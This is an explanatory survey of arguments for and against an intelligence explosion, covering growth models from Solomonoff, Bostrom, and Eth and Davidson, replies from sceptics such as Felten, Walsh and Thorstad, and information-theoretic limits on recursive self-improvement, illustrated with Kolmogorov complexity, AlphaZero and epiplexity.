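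Yudkowsky adds that computing power has doubled faster than the cost of developing it has. If cost is a fair proxy for thought, f has been below 2 for chips, but the proxy is rough because much of the money pays for factories. He did not believe the 36-month forecast. He concluded only that chips would improve much faster than they do now if their designers could speed up their own thinking.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a related model in which the research community becomes larger instead of faster. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine inference, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, it would halve every two. He wrote c for the size of the whole research community, x for the computing power a dollar buys and R for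 yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. Both c and x start at 1, and A = ln 2 / 4 reproduces the four-year halving time for a community of that size. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. When R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

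### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Besides designing faster chips, a machine could improve its algorithms or earn money to rent more computers. Yudkowsky groups these under "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking capacity a system gains by using what it has to improve itself.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he does not mean the analogy as an argument. In a reactor, each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and if k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942 had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, too, the speed of the return on an improvement matters as well as its size.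 An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would grow slowly even if each factory repaid its cost many times over, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code could use the gain immediately.

Yudkowsky describes three cases. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 and self-improvement peters out. In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, which still contributes most of the research. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly.

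The fizzle follows if returns are logarithmic, which is plausible for problems where the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself then gets back log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it has w + log(w) to invest and gets back the logarithm of that. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, successive rounds return:

6.908, 6.915, 6.915, …

The second round adds a tenth of one per cent and the third adds almost nothing. Altman's rule that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources also implies diminishing returns. If his rule were exact, an AI that contributed to its own progress only by adding some computing power would therefore see its gains dwindle.

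Doubling the computing power of a fixed chess program adds a roughly constant number of moves to its search depth and a constant number of points to its rating, so the return on hardware is logarithmic. But programmers also improved the software. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Moravec's estimate for Deep Blue's chess hardware was nearly 300 times higher than the figure Yudkowsky uses, which would make the contribution of better software even larger. The comparison shows that better algorithms can escape a logarithmic return on hardware. It does not show that a chess program could have found those algorithms, because human programmers found them.

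Yudkowsky cites evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he argues that large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. He concedes that this is a great simplification. He also lists cases that point the other way, such as science, where the number of papers grows exponentially but the world arguably changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases and that researchers need a model of what causes each curve.

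### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, the same effort produces a smaller gain. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence.

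Rising optimization power is not enough to produce an explosion. If a system past the crossover has optimization power equal to its intelligence, and intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, intelligence initially grows by one unit a year. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes when intelligence doubles.

| Intelligence reaches | Recalcitrance halves | Recalcitrance stays the same | Recalcitrance quadruples |
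|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 8.3 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 9 months | 16.6 months | 7.5 years |
| 8 | 10.5 months | 25 months | 31.5 years |
| Type of growth | hyperbolic, infinite at 12 months | exponential | slower than exponential |

Growth is explosive in the left-hand column but not in the right-hand one. In the middle column, growth is only exponential, but doublings come about three times as fast as under Moore's law. A self-improving AI could therefore outrun Moore's law without growing hyperbolically.

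Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level. A human-level AI could quickly absorb the content of the internet, its owners could buy far more hardware, and finding a single missing insight might make everything else work. He concluded that the move from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

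*Superintelligence 6* raises a good objection to the first two reasons, which is that developers would already have used any easy source of improvement on the way to human level. A machine that could read so fast, for example, would probably have read most of the internet by then. This has since happened with language models, which developers trained on vast amounts of web text long before the models could match people at most work.

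The crossover may also be far off. In the post's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Many companies have feedback of this kind, and it is usually too weak to notice. Nobody can use Bostrom's equation to determine when the feedback becomes strong, because the equation is true by definition and recalcitrance can be measured only by watching how fast intelligence rises.

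### Possible limiting factors and the replies to them

The futurist Anders Sandberg listed possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), an essay written with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, answers them one by one. In the essay, an explosion has one prerequisite. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, must be good enough to understand and improve its own design. A machine with the abilities of a household servant would not be enough. In this account, the explosion begins when a qualified AGI starts work at an AI laboratory.

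| Possible limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pay for a working AGI whatever the state of the economy |
| Slow experiments | More and better researchers would find faster ways to experiment |
| Complex software | The AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Scarce hardware | A need for supercomputers would slow only the early stages, until hardware became cheaper |
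| Bandwidth | Copies can work on separate parts of a problem and need not wait for one another |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that a 1,000-fold speed-up should come before this limit |

Several of these replies involve copying an AGI. Every human expert has to learn a field from the beginning, but an AGI that had mastered one could be copied as many times as the hardware allowed.

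On experiments, Loosemore and Goertzel reply that laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They find it implausible that research has reached the limits of talent and of experimental speed at the same moment. This is a fair reason to expect more researchers to speed things up at first, but not to expect a thousandfold speedup before experiments become the limit. Their answer on software also leaves a physical constraint, since an AGI that turns to faster hardware depends on laboratories and factories.

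They define an explosion loosely, as a rise from human level to between 100 and 1,000 times that level, even if it takes a century. A 1,000-fold rise in a century is ten doublings, one every ten years, which is a fifth of the pace of Moore's law. Someone can therefore believe in an intelligence explosion by this definition and still deny that machine intelligence will grow faster than Moore's law.

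### Better software on the same chips

The most developed recent version of the argument does not depend on faster hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). Suppose AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and the stock of chips stays fixed. They find better algorithms, training methods and data, so the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Those researchers can then find further improvements without waiting for anyone to build a new factory.

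Eth and Davidson expected a fast start because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. The chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They acknowledged that if an early system needed thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the processing needed would then fall as the software improved. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

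Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with a toy model. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the number of AGIs in the model becomes infinite after eight months. As in the chip series, progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the previous one. Researchers would have to measure whether real AI research meets that condition, and what effect holding chips, experiments and training time fixed would have.

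Progress could be fast even if it eventually fizzles. In one of their examples, the first doubling after automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer. Software then improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, a gain that takes ten years under Moore's law. If the pattern continued, AI software would improve faster than Moore's law for about six years and eleven doublings, after which its doubling time would exceed two years.

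### The objection from infinity

No machine can become infinitely fast, and it is hard to believe that a chip could be designed in 90 seconds, as the twentieth doubling would require. But the leading defenders of the view don't predict infinite speed. In a 1962 note, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Solomonoff wrote that infinities usually show that the equations have broken down. He added that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and that past performance was the basis for expecting more of them. He still thought that his research community could grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years before his equations reached infinity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level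 AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

In the 36-month series, computing speed reaches 1,000 times its starting level about a day before it is supposed to become infinite. Capping the speed at that level makes the curve physically possible and leaves the forecast for the first three years almost unchanged.

The cap matters much more if it is low. Yudkowsky argues that thought could be much faster. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. He infers that a mind could run at least a million times faster than a brain, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. That argument concerns new hardware, so it doesn't show how much software could improve on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson accept that physical limits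 would eventually end a software explosion, but say it is very uncertain how far those limits lie above the first automated researchers. If the best possible software were only eight times as efficient as those researchers, the explosive version of the toy model would stop after three doublings, less than five months after it began.

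## The view that intelligence grows more slowly than what is put into it

Some sceptics about an intelligence explosion argue that each doubling of machine intelligence takes longer than the last, even if the supply of chips, money and researchers keeps growing at the same pace. Others argue only that progress will not explode. This weaker claim does not imply slow growth, because doubling times could stay constant for decades and machine intelligence could still outgrow Moore's law.

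### Felten's T log T

In the post for Princeton CITP that used the savings account as an example, Felten accepted that intelligent machines might design better ones and asked how much better. He supposed that a machine's performance as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. With I for intelligence, T for time and k for a constant:

dI/dT = k · ln I

The shape of the growth follows in three steps:

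1. Guess that I grows roughly in line with T. Then ln I is close to ln T, and the machine improves at a speed of about k · ln T.
2. Add up that speed from the start to time T. The total is about k · (T ln T − T), and for large T the first term outweighs the second.
3. Check the guess. The logarithm of k · T · ln T is ln T plus much smaller terms, so it was safe to replace ln I with ln T.

Intelligence therefore grows like T log T, which Felten called "barely more than linear". Between T = 100 and T = 10,000, Felten's curve rises 200-fold, compared with 100-fold for a straight line.

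In this example, a machine's intelligence starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the base-2 logarithm of its current level, so it gains one unit a year at first. The right-hand column shows exponential growth from the same starting level and initial speed.

| Doubling | Time under Felten's rule | Time under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 2nd | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
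| 3rd | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 10th | 97 years | 1.4 years |
| Thousandfold rise in total | about 217 years | about 14 years |

The two rules are almost indistinguishable over the first two doublings, so a few years of fast progress would not refute Felten.

Felten based his premise on an analogy with chess, where ratings rose in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. He has studied complexity theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how much more a program can achieve with more resources, and he found it very plausible that designing machines works the same way. But he wrote that nobody can know for sure. He claimed only to have cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", and concluded that people who expect an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design would differ from chess.

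A reasonable reply to this view is that the equation describes a single designer. If cheaper chips or better software let more copies of the machine work at once, research could speed up much faster than the logarithm of one machine's intelligence grows.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Likewise, linear growth becomes exponential on an exponential scale. If J = e^I is the measure of intelligence, Felten's equation becomes dJ/dT = k · J · ln(ln J), which gives slightly faster than exponential growth. Felten's conclusion therefore depends on having a reason to measure intelligence by I rather than J.

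### Endless improvement below a ceiling

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. His paper argues against a runaway, which is the weaker of the two sceptical claims, but one of its six arguments would also support the stronger claim. That argument concerns the shrinking gains that Good did not rule out. Let a system start at 1, gain a half, and then gain half as much each time as it did the time before:

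S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

Doubling every term gives 2S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2 + S, so S = 2. After ten improvements the system has reached 1.999, and further improvements will never take it past 2. Faster thinking produced the infinity in the chip series, but here it would only bring the system to its limit sooner.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is a fraction q of the last, and the first is still a half, the ceiling is 1 + 0.5/(1 − q) times the starting level. That is 6 times the starting level when q = 0.9 and 51 times when q = 0.99. Such a ceiling could still be far above human ability.

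Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to each of Walsh's arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, pointed out that gains can shrink forever without adding up to a ceiling. The standard example is the harmonic series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

This shows that diminishing returns alone don't prove Walsh's bound. But the harmonic series is a poor model for an explosion, because its total grows like the logarithm of the number of terms. The total passes 2 at the fourth term and reaches 10 only at the 12,367th. An AI that improved this way could sustain even exponential growth only if each generation took much less time than the last. Yampolskiy also suggested that a better system might make more valuable discoveries, in which case the gains wouldn't have to shrink.

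Yampolskiy's earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), gives an example that favours Walsh. A program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the next by 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The total improvement would be about 24%.

Human writers of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, did better, but slowly. According to the online essay *Why AI may not foom*, compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs that work with whole numbers run 3.3 times faster, doubling their speed every 18 years. Typical programs that work with decimals became 8.1 times faster, doubling every 10 years. Over the same period, Moore's law would multiply transistor counts by about 46,000.

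But a compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it is a narrow test of self-improvement. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that could replace their whole approach with a better one several times, and he knew of no such system in 2015.

### Speed and the ability to learn

Walsh argued with his "fast thinking dog" that a speed advantage that doubles with Moore's law need not make a machine more intelligent, because a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that people measure intelligence partly by speed, since IQ tests are timed and a faster thinker would score higher. He also thought a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play chess decently, but admitted this would be speculation until someone could simulate a dog.

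The IQ point shows only that speed affects a score, not that a faster mind can solve problems a slower one couldn't solve with more time. John Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, distinguishes speed from ability in *Self-improving AI* (2007) but still finds speed impressive. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times faster at the same cost and could take a college course in ten minutes. His figure assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the program would run 32 times faster and the course would take about five hours. At either speed, the program would do a great deal of work but be no better at inventing its successor.

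Walsh considered one of his strongest arguments to be that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns tasks. People find it much easier to get better at a particular skill than at learning in general, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but Walsh noted that human researchers, not deep learning, had improved deep learning itself.

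Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would by definition be better at AI research too. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the machine's research could raise its intelligence much further. Yampolskiy conceded this point and called the objection probably Walsh's strongest. Walsh's observation about deep learning described the field in 2016, so later evidence could overturn it.

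### Problems that get harder as they are solved

A machine that kept improving might still progress more slowly if its subject became harder. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves write that the brain's structure is becoming harder to understand as researchers learn more about it.

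They were arguing against Kurzweil's dates, so the brake originally concerned how soon human-level AI would arrive, not how fast it would improve afterwards. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045.

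Cannon (2011) took up the option of duplication in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Language models, which came later, are a better reply because their developers took the third route, without a theory of the brain or a scan of one, and the difficulty of neuroscience did little to hold them back.

This view is more convincing as a general claim. Walsh argued that the problems a machine must solve to become more intelligent may get harder faster than the machine improves. He suggested that this may already be happening in theoretical physics. Economists have found the same pattern in other fields, where ideas become harder to find. Whether it stops an intelligence explosion depends, as in the chip series, on whether the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better at solving them.

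For some problems, mathematics fixes how the difficulty grows. In the travelling salesman problem, a program has to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* notes that, in the worst case, doubling the computing power lets the program handle only about one more city. Some problems have no general solution by computer, and others leave no room for improvement. Programmers have solved checkers, for example, so more intelligence could not produce better play.

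Walsh concedes that much of this theory concerns worst cases, and that good approximations are often enough for AI programs. Muehlhauser and Salamon make a stronger reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that no method of self-improvement could keep solving ever larger instances of such problems. They argue that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who cannot solve those problems either.

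### One mind and the society around it

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on a particular body, upbringing and set of problems as well as a brain. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from tools, language and knowledge built up over thousands of years. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. No person working alone has designed a greater intelligence, and Chollet saw no reason to expect a single machine to do so.

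Human history supports part of this argument, but comparing people with chimpanzees counts against it. As Hall notes, the two species have almost the same genes and shared a common ancestor about five million years ago. People now live all over the planet, and about as many are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees alive. Civilisation made much of the difference, but chimpanzees did not build one. A difference between minds can therefore change the surroundings that Chollet treats as the limit. A new AI would also start with access to the surroundings people have already built.

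In his own argument, Hall compares a lone self-improving AI with the whole scientific community. AI researchers had tried for fifty years to build programs that could extend their own abilities. The best known, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stalled. Hall thought a single mind, even a fast and immortal one, could get stuck in the same way because every learner has habits and assumptions that favour some ideas over others. He thought science avoids this because it has many people with different assumptions, and sooner or later one of them, such as Alfred Wegener with continental drift, is wrong in fewer ways than the rest.

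Hall concluded that self-improvement could become unlimited only once there was a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, so any takeoff would be slower than writers such as Bostrom feared. He was sceptical only about the pace, because he believed there is no upper limit on what can be learned through science, or by a machine able to imitate the scientific community.

Hall added in *Beyond AI* that the first AI computer scientist would "simply add one more scientist to the existing field". Tyler quotes this in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* and replies, as Loosemore and Goertzel did, that the AI's owner could copy it. Copying would address the shortage of labour, but a million copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots, which was Hall's main worry. In response to this kind of worry, Salamon (2011) can be cited for the argument that developers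 can edit AIs and test the variants quickly, so the copies need not be identical.

An AI that does as much research as all the world's AI researchers together might still not produce an intelligence explosion. *Why AI may not foom* describes such an AI in 2080. If the field has by then put 80 years of work into the AI's software, the AI adds one more year's worth each year. Its software improves by 1/80, or 1.25%, a year, and at that rate takes about 56 years to become twice as good (the essay gives 58).

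This result comes almost entirely from measuring the quality of software in years of research, which assumes that the field's output has never accelerated. By Eth and Davidson's estimate of software efficiency in 2025, an AI equal to the whole research community would at first double software efficiency about every six months. The essay's comparison does support the weaker sceptical claim, since an AI that only matched the community would at first progress at the community's normal pace.

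### Thorstad on sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that growth will then accelerate and stay fast until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth may not be fast enough. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same rise would take about 20 years, and most defenders of an intelligence explosion expect even faster growth.

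A short burst of rapid growth would not prove the assumption either. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic growth predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on defenders of the claim because he considers it extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Growth rarely stays exponential or hyperbolic over many orders of magnitude. Research tends to get harder, single bottlenecks can hold up a whole process, and physical limits end many growth trends. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in leading circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became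 33 million times more intelligent. This last reason most directly supports the strong claim that intelligence lags behind its inputs.

Thorstad then examines two defences of the proportionality thesis and finds both too weak. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to produce the computer instead of nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of a field, when discoveries are easiest, and that many people as intelligent as Turing could not have designed a computer.

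Bostrom's case for hyperbolic growth relied on computing capacity doubling every 18 months while the effort to improve it stayed roughly constant. If so, recalcitrance must have halved each time capacity doubled, which is the hyperbolic case of his equation. Thorstad replies that transistor counts do not measure intelligence, and that the effort was not constant, since chip makers had to increase their research about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

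Defenders can accept much of this. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth, including one by Davidson, already assume that research gets harder. He answers that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the gains in research capacity compound too. In the version of the chip series where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the eleventh takes about 58 times as much as the first, but by then the researchers are 1,024 times faster. Thorstad's general argument doesn't show whether returns to AI research diminish steeply enough to outweigh such gains.

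A defender can also dispute the low starting probability. People did the work in Thorstad's examples of slowing research, and a new drug or a better crop did not add researchers to the laboratory that produced it, whereas an AI able to do AI research would add them. That difference weakens the comparison with past research, but it is not evidence that the returns to AI research are high enough for an explosion. Those who predict one still have to supply that evidence.

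## The view that a machine cannot raise its own intelligence without outside information

One argument from information theory holds that a machine cut off from the world has almost nothing to gain by rewriting itself, however long it runs. This is more radical than the position of most sceptics about an intelligence explosion, who accept that an AI could improve itself and doubt only that the gains would stay large. In a mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008), who works on data compression, listed the central claim among the arguments against recursive self-improvement. It states that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". Algorithmic complexity is a basic concept in data compression, and most writers call it Kolmogorov complexity.

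### Information as the length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. So do the first million binary digits of π, even though they look random. By contrast, fewer than one in a thousand records of a million coin tosses has a program even ten bits shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object.

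This definition doesn't depend on running time. Two programs of equal length count the same, even if one prints x in a second and the other takes a billion years.

### Mahoney's limit

Mahoney later built a formal model of self-improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. In it, a goal is a rule that gives every output a score. Roughly, one program improves on another if it pursues the same goal and scores higher in the same running time. A self-improving program P₀ responds to a fixed signal by printing a better program P₁, which responds to the same signal by printing P₂, and so on without end. The programs receive no other input and use no random numbers.

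The limit follows in three steps:

1. Anyone who has P₀ can recreate Pₙ, the program after n rewrites, by running the chain n times.
2. A program that does this needs only a copy of P₀, a short loop and the number n, which tells the loop when to stop.
3. The loop has a fixed length, and writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits.

The complexity of the nth program therefore has an upper bound, in which c is a constant:

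K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

The third term pays for marking where the number n ends.

A program that rewrites itself a million times can gain at most about 20 to 30 bits of information, plus the constant. This is because the number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, and a code that also marks its end needs at most 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. A billion rewrites raise the 30-bit figure to only 41. If the number of rewrites doubled every two years, in step with Moore's law, the limit would rise by about one bit every two years.

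Mahoney's original one-line claim is slightly too strong, as Peter de Blanc showed on the same list. He described a machine that copies itself and gives each copy a serial number one higher than its own. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so the chain must eventually produce a machine more complex than its maker. The log₂ n term accounts for the serial number, which makes the machine no better at anything. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, accepted the proof but thought complexity was the wrong thing to measure, because a billion personal computers are not much more complex than one but can do far more work.

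Mahoney's strict definition also leaves out most of the ways people and machines improve. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney requires that self-improvement use no outside information that was unavailable at the start. He also requires that the improver know its goal and be able to test its progress. He was willing to count books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers, but he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about 10⁹ bits, while its genetic description is only 10⁷ bits, so at least 99% of what a person can know comes from outside the genes.

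In the same message, he conceded that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that would produce better output if it had more time. The model therefore treats improvements from a longer run as self-improvement, but they count for almost nothing under the complexity bound.

### From complexity to ability

A limit on information would matter if ability required information, and a theorem by Shane Legg links the two. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg studied predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

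Legg showed how to construct, for any predictor, a sequence whose every digit it predicts incorrectly. A second program runs the predictor, prints the opposite of the predicted digit, and repeats this forever. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity m must therefore have a complexity of at least m, give or take a constant.

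Together, the two results appear to prove this view. If a million rewrites add at most about 30 bits and a constant, they can raise m by no more than that. Mahoney cited Legg's paper in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, where he guessed that a recursively self-improving system needs at least the complexity of its hardware or programming language, plus some model of its environment.

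But Legg's theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, which is much more than a useful predictor needs to do. The same paper also shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that always guesses zero can learn a sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. Simple predictors can also learn any repeating pattern, however long and random the repeated part is.

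The theorem also sets an upper limit on ability, and most programs are far below it. Legg described a predictor that almost reaches the limit by running all programs up to a chosen length in parallel. This is impractical because there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. A practical AI has ample room to improve below its limit by finding ways to make the same predictions with less computation.

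A Twitter user, @atroyn, revived the argument by assuming that a more intelligent program must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* collects replies, including a commenter's counterexample in which two programs predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the starting position, the velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is both shorter and more accurate. The argument would work if the first AI were already the shortest possible program at its level of ability, but there is no reason to expect that of software written by people.

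Yudkowsky extended this reply in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He agreed that a closed system without true randomness cannot increase its complexity, but denied that much about its ability follows from this. Random changes to a program raise its complexity as fast as possible, but the program learns nothing from them. Conversely, he imagined a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads across galaxies. The civilisation would have a complexity of about 400 bits, much less than a human brain's, but its mathematicians would be far better than ours. On this account, a closed system's mathematical ability is limited to roughly the level such a civilisation could reach. That limit is too high to constrain any real machine, though the example relies on unlimited computing power.

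### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself games such as chess and Go, is a real example of the difference between information and ability. It began with the rules and no human games. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked ahead to see where they led, so the two together played better than the network alone. The program played against itself, then adjusted the network to better match the search and the results of the games. It repeated this cycle until it played far better than any person.

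As measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from playing games. A commenter in *Contra Anton* points out that the source code for AlphaZero after one game differs from the code for AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games by only about four characters, which set the number of games. Anyone with enough time could run the one-game version to obtain the other, but a person who wants a strong opponent today needs the version that has already played 10²⁰ games.

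The example also answers an apparent proof of impossibility that Yampolskiy presents. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of its own computation, the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This reasoning is valid if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". With a time limit, there is no contradiction, because a new copy of AlphaZero cannot beat a grandmaster in the next hour even though a trained copy can.

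However, board games are an unusually favourable case. AlphaZero can use the rules to simulate every consequence of a move and determine with certainty who won. The rules fully determine what good play is, so the program needed only enough computation to work it out. Other facts cannot be worked out this way. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, an AI cannot learn the result by building a cleverer successor. Similarly, AlphaZero could not learn which opening its next opponent prefers, however much it played against itself.

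AlphaZero did not recursively improve itself either. It became better at chess, but human researchers designed its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout training.

### Measuring what computation adds

Even if AlphaZero gained no information in the usual sense, it did gain knowledge. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information that takes the learner's limited computing power into account. They note that AlphaZero's network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, produced by thousands of hours of computing from a very short description.

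Their definition starts with a set of data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can model the data within that time, it picks the one with the smallest total:

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode X with its help

The first part, the length of the chosen program, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract. The second part, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that learner. Random noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since it has no pattern worth storing in the program. An endlessly repeating pattern is low in both.

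Computation can increase either quantity. A good pseudorandom generator, of the kind cryptographers believe exists, might turn a 256-bit seed into a million binary digits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 256 bits. A learner with neither the seed nor the time to search for it would find nearly a million bits of unpredictable information in them, but no structure to learn.

To see when computation creates structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. They filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

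| Rule | What the language models did | Structure to learn | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly learned to predict perfectly | little | little |
| 30 | made no progress | none | maximal |
| 54 | kept improving with more computing power | much | moderate |

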